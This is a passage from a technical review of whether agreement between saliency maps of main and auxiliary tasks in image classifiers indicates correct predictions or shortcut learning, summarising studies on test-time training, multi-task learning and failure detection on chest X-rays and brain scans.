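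The meaning of overlap therefore depends on the auxiliary task. Agreement is reassuring when both tasks should rely on the same evidence, but it is a reason for suspicion when the auxiliary task's evidence should be irrelevant to the main task. Rotation can be either kind of task, depending on the photograph, and the agreement score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Wrong answers with the map on the right object

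Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, sorted predictions by how their saliency maps relate to regions that people had marked. Let S be the pixels the map selects and G the pixels in the marked region. The method computes the IoU of the two regions and two further scores:

- ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the object that the map covers
- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the map that lies on the object

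Combining these scores with the correctness of the prediction gives eight patterns. The examples come from a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs.

| Where the map lies | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole object | "Human aligned": a trailer truck | "Confuser": a moped called a motor scooter |
| On part of the object | "Sufficient subset": a tractor recognised by its tyre | "Insufficient subset": a shopping cart with two whippets in it, called a whippet |
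| On the object and its surroundings | "Context dependent": a streetcar and its tracks | "Context confusion": a trailer truck beside a field, called a harvester |
| Mostly off the object | "Sufficient context": a snowmobile recognised by a helmet | "Distractor": a moped in front of a church, called a church |

Every row of the table has an entry in both columns, so each combination occurs, but Boggust and colleagues do not report how often. They made their ImageNet maps with LIME, which estimates each region's importance from many altered copies of the image, and compared them with a human annotation instead of a map from a second task. Still, an auxiliary map that covered the object perfectly would agree with the map for the moped that the network misclassified as a motor scooter.

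Some of the wrong predictions are debatable. A moped and a motor scooter are hard to tell apart, and the photograph of the shopping cart also contains whippets. Comparing maps cannot detect an error that exists only because the dataset allows one label per picture.

A map that lies off the object isn't always a bad sign. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist the maps of a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. When the network used both the lesion and the skin around it, the dermatologist found this interesting, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. Other maps lay mostly off the lesion, on surrounding skin or on artefacts in the picture. Some of these predictions were wrong, but others were right because certain artefacts appeared only in the dataset's benign images. After seeing how many such images there were, the dermatologist said "I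 would discard the model". That was a sensible judgement of the network, even though it was based partly on correct predictions.

### Training a network to use the right region

If well-placed maps and correct predictions go together, training that moves the maps to the right region should also improve the predictions. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this by giving networks masks of the relevant evidence during training only.

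The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, which destroys any pattern there.
- ActDiff shows the network both the original and the shuffled image and penalises differences between its internal representations of the two.
- Adversarial training has a similar aim but uses a second network that tries to tell the two representations apart.
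- GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class logits.
- RRR, the method from *Right for the Right Reasons*, does the same with the logarithms of the class probabilities.

The first experiment used artificial images in which a network had to tell one cross from two. In training, a small box in one corner always indicated the correct answer, and in testing the boxes were in the opposite corners. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got every test image wrong. The alternative training methods improved the predictions, and all except masked training moved the saliency maps away from the box. Across all training runs, greater overlap between map and mask was associated with better performance.

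Real X-rays were different. For the enlarged-heart task, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital dataset and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these shares. For pneumonia, the researchers split the sick patients in the same way by the direction from which the X-ray was taken. AUC in the table is the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Overlap is the IoU between the mask and the brightest pixels of the gradient map.

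| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For the heart, masked training gave the best predictions but slightly worse maps than ordinary training. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the map overlap fell a little. GradMask had the best maps for pneumonia, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Without the reversed shares, GradMask raised the heart maps' score from 0.48 to 0.55, while the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

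In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues came closer to the per-image question by averaging integrated-gradients maps separately for correct and incorrect predictions. They saw an obvious difference between the two averages for the artificial images, but not for the X-rays, with or without the shift. The X-ray result is some evidence against the idea that maps for wrong predictions usually highlight different places than maps for correct ones. The evidence is weak because an average over hundreds of X-rays hides differences that vary from patient to patient, the comparison was by eye, and each map was for a single task.

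The researchers also give reasons why the masks might have failed. A network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to something similar outside it, and a shortcut can lie within the mask, where none of these methods would penalise it. The datasets were small and the shifts large, so map and performance could be more closely related in other settings. The contrast between the crosses and the X-rays matters most for two-task maps. The crosses were in one fixed place away from the object, so a map could reveal them, whereas a difference between hospitals may affect the whole X-ray.

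### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Map agreement would be most valuable if it revealed a shortcut that nobody suspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether single-task maps can do this. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added an artificial signal to one class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

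The researchers tested whether a network relied on the signal by adding it to images that the network had not assigned to the affected class, then counting how many it reassigned to that class. A "spurious" network reassigned more than 85% of these images and a "normal" one fewer than 10%. They then compared maps using SSIM. The table gives the results for the text tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
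|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious against normal network, image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the maps do mark the tag, which is useful to anyone who already suspects it. But in the third row, maps of networks that did not use the tag also resembled a map of the tag alone, in some cases almost as closely. A marked tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it.

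The second row simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not alert such a user. Except for Guided Backpropagation, the scores count as weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a user usually has no normal network for comparison, and noisy maps differ between training runs anyway. The background blur was even harder to detect, and no map method reliably revealed it even to someone who knew what to look for.

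The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For spurious networks, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The only group to reject a spurious network had been told about the shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and its subtitle says some explanations may be effective after all.

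A second task could reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about, but only if the shortcut is useless for that task, which is hard to ensure when nobody has thought of the shortcut. If the age head used the tag and the rotation head used the bones, their maps would differ on tagged X-rays. But printed text is also an excellent clue to which way up an image is, so the rotation head might well use the tag too, and the maps would then agree on it.

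### The case for comparing maps with a reference

*Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) provides the best support for the idea behind map agreement. It averages the agreement between a network's maps and human masks over a whole dataset. One of its scores is the share of images on which the map's brightest point lies inside the mask.

The experiment used pairs of networks, one trained with a shortcut and one without. In the first pair, which classified handwritten digits, each image had a coloured square in the corner. The square's colour matched the digit in one training set and was random in the other. In the second pair, which judged whether a person was smiling, black hair went with smiling in one training set and hair colour was irrelevant in the other. The mask was the digit in the first pair and the mouth in the second. The ordinary test set contained the shortcut.

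| Network | Accuracy, ordinary test set | Accuracy without the shortcut | Brightest point in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits, matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiles, balanced hair colours | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% |
| Smiles, biased hair colours | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% |

The networks with a shortcut were slightly more accurate on the ordinary test set than those without one, but the saliency maps clearly separated the two groups without anyone having to guess what the shortcut was. An auxiliary task that reliably depends on the right region, such as detecting whether the mouth is open, could perhaps replace the human mask.

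The same table shows why this does not establish the per-image claim. The biased smile network's brightest point was outside the mouth on practically every image, yet the network was right on 93.6% of them. A score that is the same for every image has a failure AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. So although the comparison identified the faulty network, it could not distinguish that network's wrong answers from its right ones.

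Comparing maps between networks also has limits, because similarly accurate networks can use different parts of an image. When Bang and colleagues trained three smile classifiers on balanced data, all were 92% to 93% accurate, but the map's brightest point lay on the mouth in 84% of images for one and in 0.2% for another, which mostly used the nose. A person can recognise a smile from either feature. Among 195 ImageNet networks, some with well-aligned maps were less accurate than others with poorly aligned maps. Alignment also did not predict how well a network's features worked on CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs, when the classifier had one example per class.

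### Changing the attribute instead of comparing maps

A two-headed network also allows a more direct test of whether the main task depends on the auxiliary one. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained networks with one head to predict a disease and another to predict the patient's age. They multiplied the age head's gradient by a chosen factor before it reached the shared layers. A positive factor makes the shared features carry more information about age, and a negative one removes it. They trained five networks at each of 25 factors, giving 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees.

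For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a new head could predict age from the frozen features, and how much the true and false positive rates varied with age. If this unfairness rises and falls with the amount of age information, the network is using age as a shortcut. The first three rows of the table are for effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Only the size of the correlation matters, because its sign depends on how the researchers measured age information.

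| Condition and attribute | Training data | Size of correlation | Shortcut found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | Yes, weak |
| Effusion, age | Patients with effusion 11.2 years older on average | 0.67 | Yes, strong |
| Effusion, age | Balanced by age | 0.12, not significant | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18, not significant | No |

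The results also show that shared features can contain information that goes unused. Some networks trained on balanced data and some trained on biased data predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. But performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. Similarly, overlapping maps show that two heads draw on the same region, but not that one head's prediction would change if the network lost the information the other needs.

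For acne, Brown and colleagues concluded that the network's unfairness probably did not come from an age shortcut, because changing the amount of age information did not systematically change the unfairness. Other evidence had suggested a shortcut, since patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age.

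Their test takes far more computation than drawing two maps because it requires training many networks. It also requires someone to already suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it. It measures a network's behaviour across groups of patients, so it cannot rank individual predictions by their risk of error.

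## What comparisons of maps across tasks have found

Chen and colleagues produced saliency maps of the same images for a main task and several auxiliary objectives. Their method, Improved Test-Time Adaptation (ITTA), is a form of test-time training, which uses an auxiliary task to adjust a classifier on each new image before it makes a prediction.

### Test-time training

In the version by Sun and colleagues, a jointly trained network receives an unlabelled photograph. Software makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies, rotates them by known angles and measures the rotation head's loss. Ten small gradient steps then adjust the shared layers to reduce this loss. The animal head's weights stay fixed, and it predicts from the adjusted features. The standard version discards the adjustment afterwards, while an online version keeps it for the next image.

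How much test-time training helps depends on the auxiliary task. Sun and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on video frames from seven of its classes. Compared with joint training alone, test-time training raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, but left it at 70.2% for aeroplanes. Even people often cannot tell which way up a plane in an empty sky is, and most of the aeroplane frames the researchers inspected had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation. A rotation map for a frame with these margins would probably highlight them and differ from the "aeroplane" map, although the network recognised most of the aeroplanes.

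An auxiliary task can also seem relevant without improving a network's predictions. In *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026), some networks that learned an auxiliary task detected malignant lesions no better than a network without one. One such task was classifying the shape of lesions in mammograms.

Chen and colleagues therefore let the network learn its auxiliary loss. They compute a list of features z for an image, and a second list z′ after altering the image's style inside the network. A plain consistency loss is the distance between the two lists. ITTA first passes their difference through a small subnetwork f_w:

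L = ‖f_w(z − z′)‖

The subnetwork stacks layers of the form ReLU(a·h + b), with a separate a and b for each feature, so it can ignore some differences and amplify others.

During training, the researchers adjust f_w so that the learned loss and the main loss change the feature extractor's N weights in the same direction. Each loss's gradient has one number per weight. The researchers standardise both gradients to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then minimise the distance between them. The squared distance is 2N(1 − r), where r is the Pearson correlation of the two gradients, so minimising it maximises r. The correlation is computed across weights, and the procedure does not compare regions of an image.

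At test time, ITTA inserts a small new block after each of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 and adjusts only the new blocks.

### The two giraffes

On the giraffe picture, the Grad-CAM maps for the main loss and the learned loss highlight both animals, while those for rotation and the plain consistency loss highlight only one. The entropy map also highlights both giraffes, but its bright region does not line up with that of the main loss. Chen and colleagues saw similar patterns in their other examples and attributed ITTA's higher accuracy to them.

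The table gives accuracy in per cent on PACS, a collection of 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles. Models were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, and the results were averaged over 60 trials per style. In the first four rows, the test-time updates changed only the new blocks.

| Objective at test time | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
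| Learned consistency | 84.7 | 78.0 | 94.5 | 78.2 | 83.8 |
| Plain consistency | 83.1 | 74.6 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| Entropy | 79.9 | 77.3 | 94.8 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Rotation | 81.1 | 75.2 | 94.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 |
| None, after training with learned consistency | 83.3 | 76.0 | 94.4 | 76.7 | 82.8 |

The objective with the best-matching maps had the highest average, which fits the explanation. But a baseline network without any auxiliary objective averaged 81.4%, so 1.4 of ITTA's 2.4 points of improvement were present before the network adjusted to a test image. The three objectives with poorly matching maps had nearly the same average, although the entropy map highlighted both giraffes and the other two highlighted one. On photographs, rotation and entropy did at least as well as the learned loss. The original rotation method, which changes the network's own weights instead of new blocks, averaged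 83.0%, so the result also depends on which weights a task changes.

Across five image collections, ITTA averaged 60.2% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, though it was slightly less accurate on the largest collection. The adjustment raised the time per image from 0.004 to 0.021 seconds.

The giraffe picture is fairly weak evidence about task alignment, because Chen and colleagues chose a few examples and did not score the similarity of the maps. It is not evidence about which predictions are correct, because they did not compare correctly classified images with misclassified ones, and a map of the main loss requires the true label.

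### Gradients of weights and gradients of pixels

A theorem by Sun and colleagues supports the idea that aligned tasks help each other at test time. It assumes that the main loss is convex and β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move. It also assumes that the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses with respect to the weights are no longer than G. If the inner product of the two gradients exceeds some positive number ε, one gradient step of size ε/(βG²) that lowers the auxiliary loss also lowers the main loss.

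The reason is that smoothness limits how far the main loss can depart from a straight line:

ℓₘ(after) ≤ ℓₘ(before) − η⟨∇ℓₘ, ∇ℓₛ⟩ + (β/2)η²‖∇ℓₛ‖²

The middle term subtracts more than ηε, and the last term adds at most βη²G²/2. With the chosen step size, the main loss falls by more than ε²/(2βG²).

Deep networks are not convex, so Sun and colleagues also tested the idea experimentally. They used 75 versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, at five levels of severity. For each version, they plotted the average inner product of the two gradients against the improvement from test-time training. The correlation was 0.93 for standard test-time training and 0.89 for the online version.

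Each point in that plot averages 10,000 images, and averaging can make a negligible correlation across single images nearly perfect. Suppose the inner product and the benefit share a component that varies between test sets with a variance of 1, and each has independent noise with a variance of 100 per image. The correlation across single images is then 1/101, or about 0.01. Averaging 10,000 images reduces the noise variance to 0.01, which raises the correlation to 0.99. The measured 0.93 is therefore good evidence about kinds of corruption but weak evidence about any single image.

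The theorem also doesn't concern saliency maps, because its gradients show how the losses change with the network's weights and not with the pixels. A network with one shared linear layer W and two linear heads u and v shows how far apart the two can be. For an image x, the heads output uᵀWx and vᵀWx. If e₁ and e₂ are the differences between the targets and these outputs, and each loss is half the squared error, the inner products are

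- for the weights of the shared layer: e₁e₂ (u·v)(x·x)
- for the pixels, using the two outputs: uᵀWWᵀv

Let the shared layer W be diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and let the two heads have weights u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −0.5). Then u·v is 0.5, but uᵀWWᵀv is 1 − 2 = −1. The cosine similarity is 0.32 between the heads' weights and −0.32 between their pixel gradients, (1, 2) and (1, −1). The sign reverses because the shared layer doubles the second feature, for which the heads' weights have opposite signs.

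For the image x = (1, 1), the main output is 3 and the auxiliary output is 0. The table shows what one auxiliary step of size 0.1 does for three sets of targets.

| Main target | Auxiliary target | Inner product, weights | Inner product, pixels | Main output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3.1, closer to the target |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2.9, further away |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3.1, further away |

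The maps are identical in all three rows because they do not depend on the targets, yet test-time training helps in only one. If the maps came from the two losses, as they did for ITTA, each pixel gradient would also contain its task's error, and the pixel products would be −1, 1 and 0, the opposite of the weight products. The two kinds of inner product are guaranteed to have the same sign only in special cases, such as when WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the maps come from the losses.

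Chen and colleagues write that similar hot zones guarantee an improvement from test-time adaptation, but their theorem guarantees one only when weight gradients are aligned. In the pictures chosen for their figure, training for aligned weight gradients also produced overlapping saliency maps.

Weight gradients would be a poor sign of correctness in any case. Their inner product contains e₁, which is zero when the main output is exactly right, as in the last row of the table. When the classifier is confident and correct, the main gradient is close to zero, so a large inner product is more likely on images with a large main loss, many of which the network misclassifies.

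### Maps and transfer between tasks

The best evidence that similar maps mean related tasks comes from *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Song and colleagues compared networks' attribution maps (another name for saliency maps) to predict how useful a network trained for one task would be as a starting point for another. An earlier project, Taskonomy, measured this directly by training a transfer between every pair of tasks, which took thousands of hours on graphics processors. Song and colleagues needed about 20 hours for the same 20 networks.

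The networks performed tasks such as estimating depth, detecting edges, removing noise and naming the objects or the type of place in a picture. Each had been trained separately, but all had the same type of encoder, the part that turns an image into features. The researchers gave every network the same set of about 1,000 unlabelled images. For each image, they computed a map for every number in the encoder's output and averaged the maps. To compare two networks, they computed the cosine similarity between the networks' averaged maps of each image, then averaged it over all images. The distance between the networks was one divided by this average.

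These distances were checked against Taskonomy's transfer results. For each target task, the five networks that had transferred best counted as good sources. When layer-wise relevance propagation on everyday photographs was used to pick the three networks with the most similar maps for each task, about 85% of the picks were good sources, compared with the 26% expected from choosing at random among the other 19 networks. The absolute values of plain gradients generally did worse than both relevance propagation and gradient times input.

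The researchers also compared map similarity with a measure of how strongly the networks' internal features were correlated. Over all pairs of networks, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.66, so map similarity matched the overall pattern much better than the exact ranking of pairs. If the calculation included the 20 comparisons of a network with itself, which are perfect by both measures, they would help explain the gap.

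This supports the task-level claim more firmly than the giraffe figure does, because it uses a score, a known answer and no hand-picked images. The networks also shared no layers that could have made their maps overlap. However, Song and colleagues tested 18 more networks from the internet and found that similar architecture can also make maps alike. A ResNet50's maps were closer to those of larger ResNets than to those of other networks trained for the same classification task.

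The study gives less support to conclusions about single images. Song and colleagues caution that one or two images may suggest a relation between tasks that does not exist, and they average across images to remove such deviations. Map agreement can indicate whether the prediction for a single image is correct only if those deviations are related to mistakes. The study could not test this because it used no labels and its maps explained the encoder's features rather than any prediction.

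### Training tasks to have similar maps

If agreement between tasks is a good thing, a network could learn to produce it. Bai and Zhao (2022), in *Saliency-Regularized Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added a penalty for differences between tasks' gradients. Their starting point was that related tasks look at similar places, such as the mouth for both "smiling" and "mouth slightly open". With A for the features of the last shared convolutional layer and fᵢ for the output of task i, training minimises

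Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ (ωᵢⱼ/Ω) · dist(∂fᵢ/∂A, ∂fⱼ/∂A)

Lᵢ is the ordinary loss of task i. The network learns the weights ωᵢⱼ, which sum to Ω, so it can put most of the penalty on pairs of tasks it identifies as similar. The researchers choose λ, the penalty's overall strength.

They justify the penalty with a theorem: two smooth functions that are both zero for a black image are the same function if and only if their gradients are equal everywhere. Equality at one point is not enough. For example, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x² both have a gradient of 1 at x = 0.5, but their values there are 0.5 and 0.25. With a decision threshold of 0.4, one task would answer "yes" and the other "no". Equal gradients on a single image therefore don't show that the two answers match or that either is right. If the gradients were equal on every image, the two tasks would compute the same function.

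Bai and Zhao tested the method on three image collections, each with many yes-or-no tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The strongest alternative on all three was PCGrad, which removes conflicts between the tasks' weight gradients.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 10 tasks | CelebA faces, 16 tasks | COCO photographs, 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 92.65 | 86.83 | 79.23 |
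| Shared layers only | 94.70 | 89.24 | 85.11 |
| PCGrad | 95.11 | 90.11 | 85.42 |
| Gradient penalty | 95.82 | 90.15 | 85.68 |
| Gradient penalty with PCGrad | 96.03 | 90.26 | 85.87 |

Most of the improvement over separate networks came from sharing layers. The penalty added another 0.6 to 1.1 points, but the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs. On COCO, the network with the penalty found only 29% of the objects present, which the accuracy figure obscures.

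A further experiment removed part of the method, and accuracy fell to 94.92%, 89.74% and 85.18%. According to the paper's text, this part was the learned weights ωᵢⱼ, so the penalty applied equally to every pair of tasks, but the table labels the row as having no penalty. If the text is right, making all tasks agree helped little, and most of the benefit came from learning which tasks should agree.

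Forcing agreement on unsuitable tasks makes predictions worse. On artificial data with competing tasks, the prediction error was 1.39 without the penalty and 2.73 at λ = 1. Bai and Zhao argue that the learned weights can avoid such competition by shrinking to zero. But the weights always add up to one after division by Ω, so they cannot all shrink to zero, and protection against competition must come from choosing a small λ.

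The network learned mostly plausible relations, such as those between cats and dogs, couches and beds, and goatees and sideburns. Black, brown and wavy hair also formed a group. Black and brown hair occupy the same part of a face, but a "yes" for one usually means a "no" for the other. Serianni and colleagues treat similar overlaps on the same collection of faces as a possible sign of bias, whereas Bai and Zhao encourage them because they can raise average accuracy. Neither interpretation shows which faces a network misclassifies. A network trained to make its maps agree might even be harder to check this way, because agreement would become more common across all images, including misclassified ones.

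### Two comparisons on brain scans

Age and Alzheimer's disease both change the brain, so one would expect a network that predicts age and a network that detects Alzheimer's to use some of the same evidence. *3D Grid-Attention Networks for Interpretable Age and Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* (Lam, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) measured this overlap, using one network trained to estimate a person's age from an MRI scan and another trained to tell people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. The data came from 329 people with the disease and 687 without it.

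Lam and colleagues compared attention maps, not gradient maps. Each network contains two attention modules, one after the third convolutional layer and one after the fourth. Each module computes a weight for every position in the brain and multiplies the features there by it. The weights show where a module lets information through, but not how changes there would affect the final answer. For each person, Lam and colleagues kept the positions whose weight exceeded the map's mean by some multiple of its standard deviation. They then computed the Jaccard index between the age region and the Alzheimer's region.

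| Threshold | First module, healthy | First module, Alzheimer's | Second module, healthy | Second module, Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The maps overlap more in the first module, where the features are simpler. In the second module, the overlap shrinks as the threshold falls, even though a lower threshold selects more of the brain. A likely reason is that the age network used widespread regions, while the Alzheimer's network concentrated on the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The Jaccard index, which measures the overlap, cannot exceed the size of the smaller region divided by that of the larger. If the age region were ten times as large as the ventricles, the index could be at most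 0.1, even if the age region contained all of them. The table has no chance baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the first module's overlap comes from the shape of the brain.

Lam and colleagues averaged the overlap by diagnosis and found little difference between healthy people and patients, except in the second module at the lowest threshold, where the overlap was 0.10 for healthy people and 0.20 for patients. The age network was off by an average of 4.0 years for healthy people and 5.7 years for patients, so its predictions were less accurate for the group with more overlap. This is weak evidence against the per-image claim, because the age network was trained only on healthy brains and would probably do worse on patients anyway.

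The researchers could have used the same data to test whether the overlap differed between correct and incorrect diagnoses. The Alzheimer's network was correct for 86.8% of 991 people, which leaves about 130 mistakes. If agreement were unrelated to correctness, the AUROC for predicting that many mistakes from agreement would usually fall within about 0.05 of 0.5, so the test could have detected a moderate effect.

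Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task learning for the automatic grading of enlarged perivascular space burden*, used an auxiliary task that should rely on the same evidence as the main task. Perivascular spaces are fluid-filled gaps around small blood vessels, and doctors grade how many are visible in each of two brain regions. The multi-task network predicted both grades and marked the individual spaces. A baseline network predicted only the grades, and a third, "conditional" network took the spaces marked by another network as extra input. The researchers trained each network three times from different random starting points and averaged the predictions.

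| Network | Mean average precision | Accuracy, basal ganglia | Accuracy, centrum semiovale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.1% | 58.5% | 48.0% |
| Conditional | 60.2% | 62.9% | 51.2% |
| Multi-task | 64.1% | 65.7% | 51.2% |

On a scan with many enlarged spaces, some of the brightest parts of the multi-task network's Grad-CAM map lay on visible spaces. The first-layer maps of the other two networks did not appear to highlight them at all. Better-placed maps accompanied better grading overall, but in the centrum semiovale, a region of white matter, the conditional network was exactly as accurate as the multi-task one despite its poorer maps.

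The example scan does not show whether the tasks agree. Phitidis and colleagues computed its map from the mean of two probabilities, one for the highest grade in each brain region. The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, so the map blends the two tasks. If one region's prediction depended on the spaces and the other's on something else, the map could show both. The map also comes from only one of the three training runs.

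The correct grade is uncertain in this task. Two trained observers graded 62 of the scans, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.66 for the basal ganglia and 0.36 for the centrum semiovale, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network could therefore use exactly the right spaces and still be marked wrong on a scan that another observer would have graded differently. Phitidis and colleagues found that the network's confident predictions were generally more accurate, but they did not compare the maps with accuracy.

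### Agreement split by correctness

No published study appears to report how well agreement between two tasks' saliency maps ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. The closest is an appendix to *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024). It compares Grad-CAM maps from a coarse classifier, which names a broad category, with maps from a fine-grained one, which names a narrower class within it. Both of its measures of agreement are higher for correct predictions.

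That is the only direct evidence for the claim from comparisons of two tasks' maps. It is limited, because a difference between averages doesn't show how well agreement would identify wrong predictions. Suppose the correlations between the maps were normally distributed, with an average of 0.6 for correct predictions and 0.5 for wrong ones. The failure AUROC would be 0.92 if the standard deviation in each group were 0.05, but only 0.59 if it were 0.3.

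The measures also have weaknesses. The overlap score counts the pixels at which both maps exceed 0.001. On maps scaled from 0 to 1, almost any positive value passes that threshold, so the count partly measures how much of the picture the maps cover, which favours large, easily recognised subjects. The correlation score compares values only within the overlapping region, so it ignores areas that only one classifier used.

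Coarse and fine labels are also logically connected, unlike an animal's name and a photograph's rotation. If the fine classifier predicts "giraffe" and the coarse one predicts "bird", at least one is wrong, and a user can see this without any maps. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* links such inconsistent predictions to classifiers that focus on different regions. The maps would be worth computing only if they revealed mistakes that can't be found by comparing the two labels.

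*Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) averaged the 512 channels of a late layer in a scene classifier and compared the resulting map with where people looked. The two matched poorly whether or not the classifier had named the scene correctly. This is only an analogy for comparing maps across tasks, since the second map came from human gaze. The averaged map also does not depend on which class the network chose, so it is less likely than a Grad-CAM map to differ between right and wrong answers.

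## Whether saliency maps reveal wrong predictions

Researchers have tested single saliency maps against the correctness of individual predictions much more thoroughly than pairs of maps from two tasks. Most of these tests compare the map with a standard, usually a region where the evidence ought to be, such as the chest in a chest X-ray. In the two-task version, the auxiliary map would be the standard. If a map reveals few mistakes even when compared with a good standard, agreement between two tasks' maps is less likely to reveal them.

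### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues ran the largest such test. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and combines information across them. They tested both networks on 21,834 other X-rays from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network predicted whether up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, were present in each X-ray, for a total of 303,768 predictions per network.

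Between 47% and 66% of the findings that a network marked as present were actually absent, depending on the network and the site. The decision thresholds chosen at the NIH also worked badly elsewhere. DenseNet detected 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well by their likelihood of edema. Each site therefore had its own mix of errors, and a warning about individual predictions would be most useful in that situation.

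To score each map, the researchers used a separate segmentation network that outlines the lungs and heart, and drew a slightly enlarged region around both. Their score, called anatomical enrichment, is

E = (share of the map that lies in the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the map's total saliency, E is 1.6. E is 1 for a map spread evenly over the image. Dividing by the size of the region matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

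Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues predicted that correct flags would have higher enrichment than false ones, and that adding enrichment to the network's confidence would improve failure detection at the new sites. They measured confidence by the margin, which is the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold, and by mirror agreement, which is how little the output changes when the X-ray is flipped left to right. They combined the two measures into one score, with or without enrichment, using a logistic model fitted on half of the NIH test patients. The table gives the failure AUROC for flags, using Grad-CAM maps.

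| Network and site | Flags (false) | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror agreement | Same, with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 9,296 (5,908) | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 480 (226) | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 1,160 (656) | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT, NIH | 9,603 (6,267) | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT, Stanford | 679 (330) | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
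| ViT, Hanoi | 1,502 (946) | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

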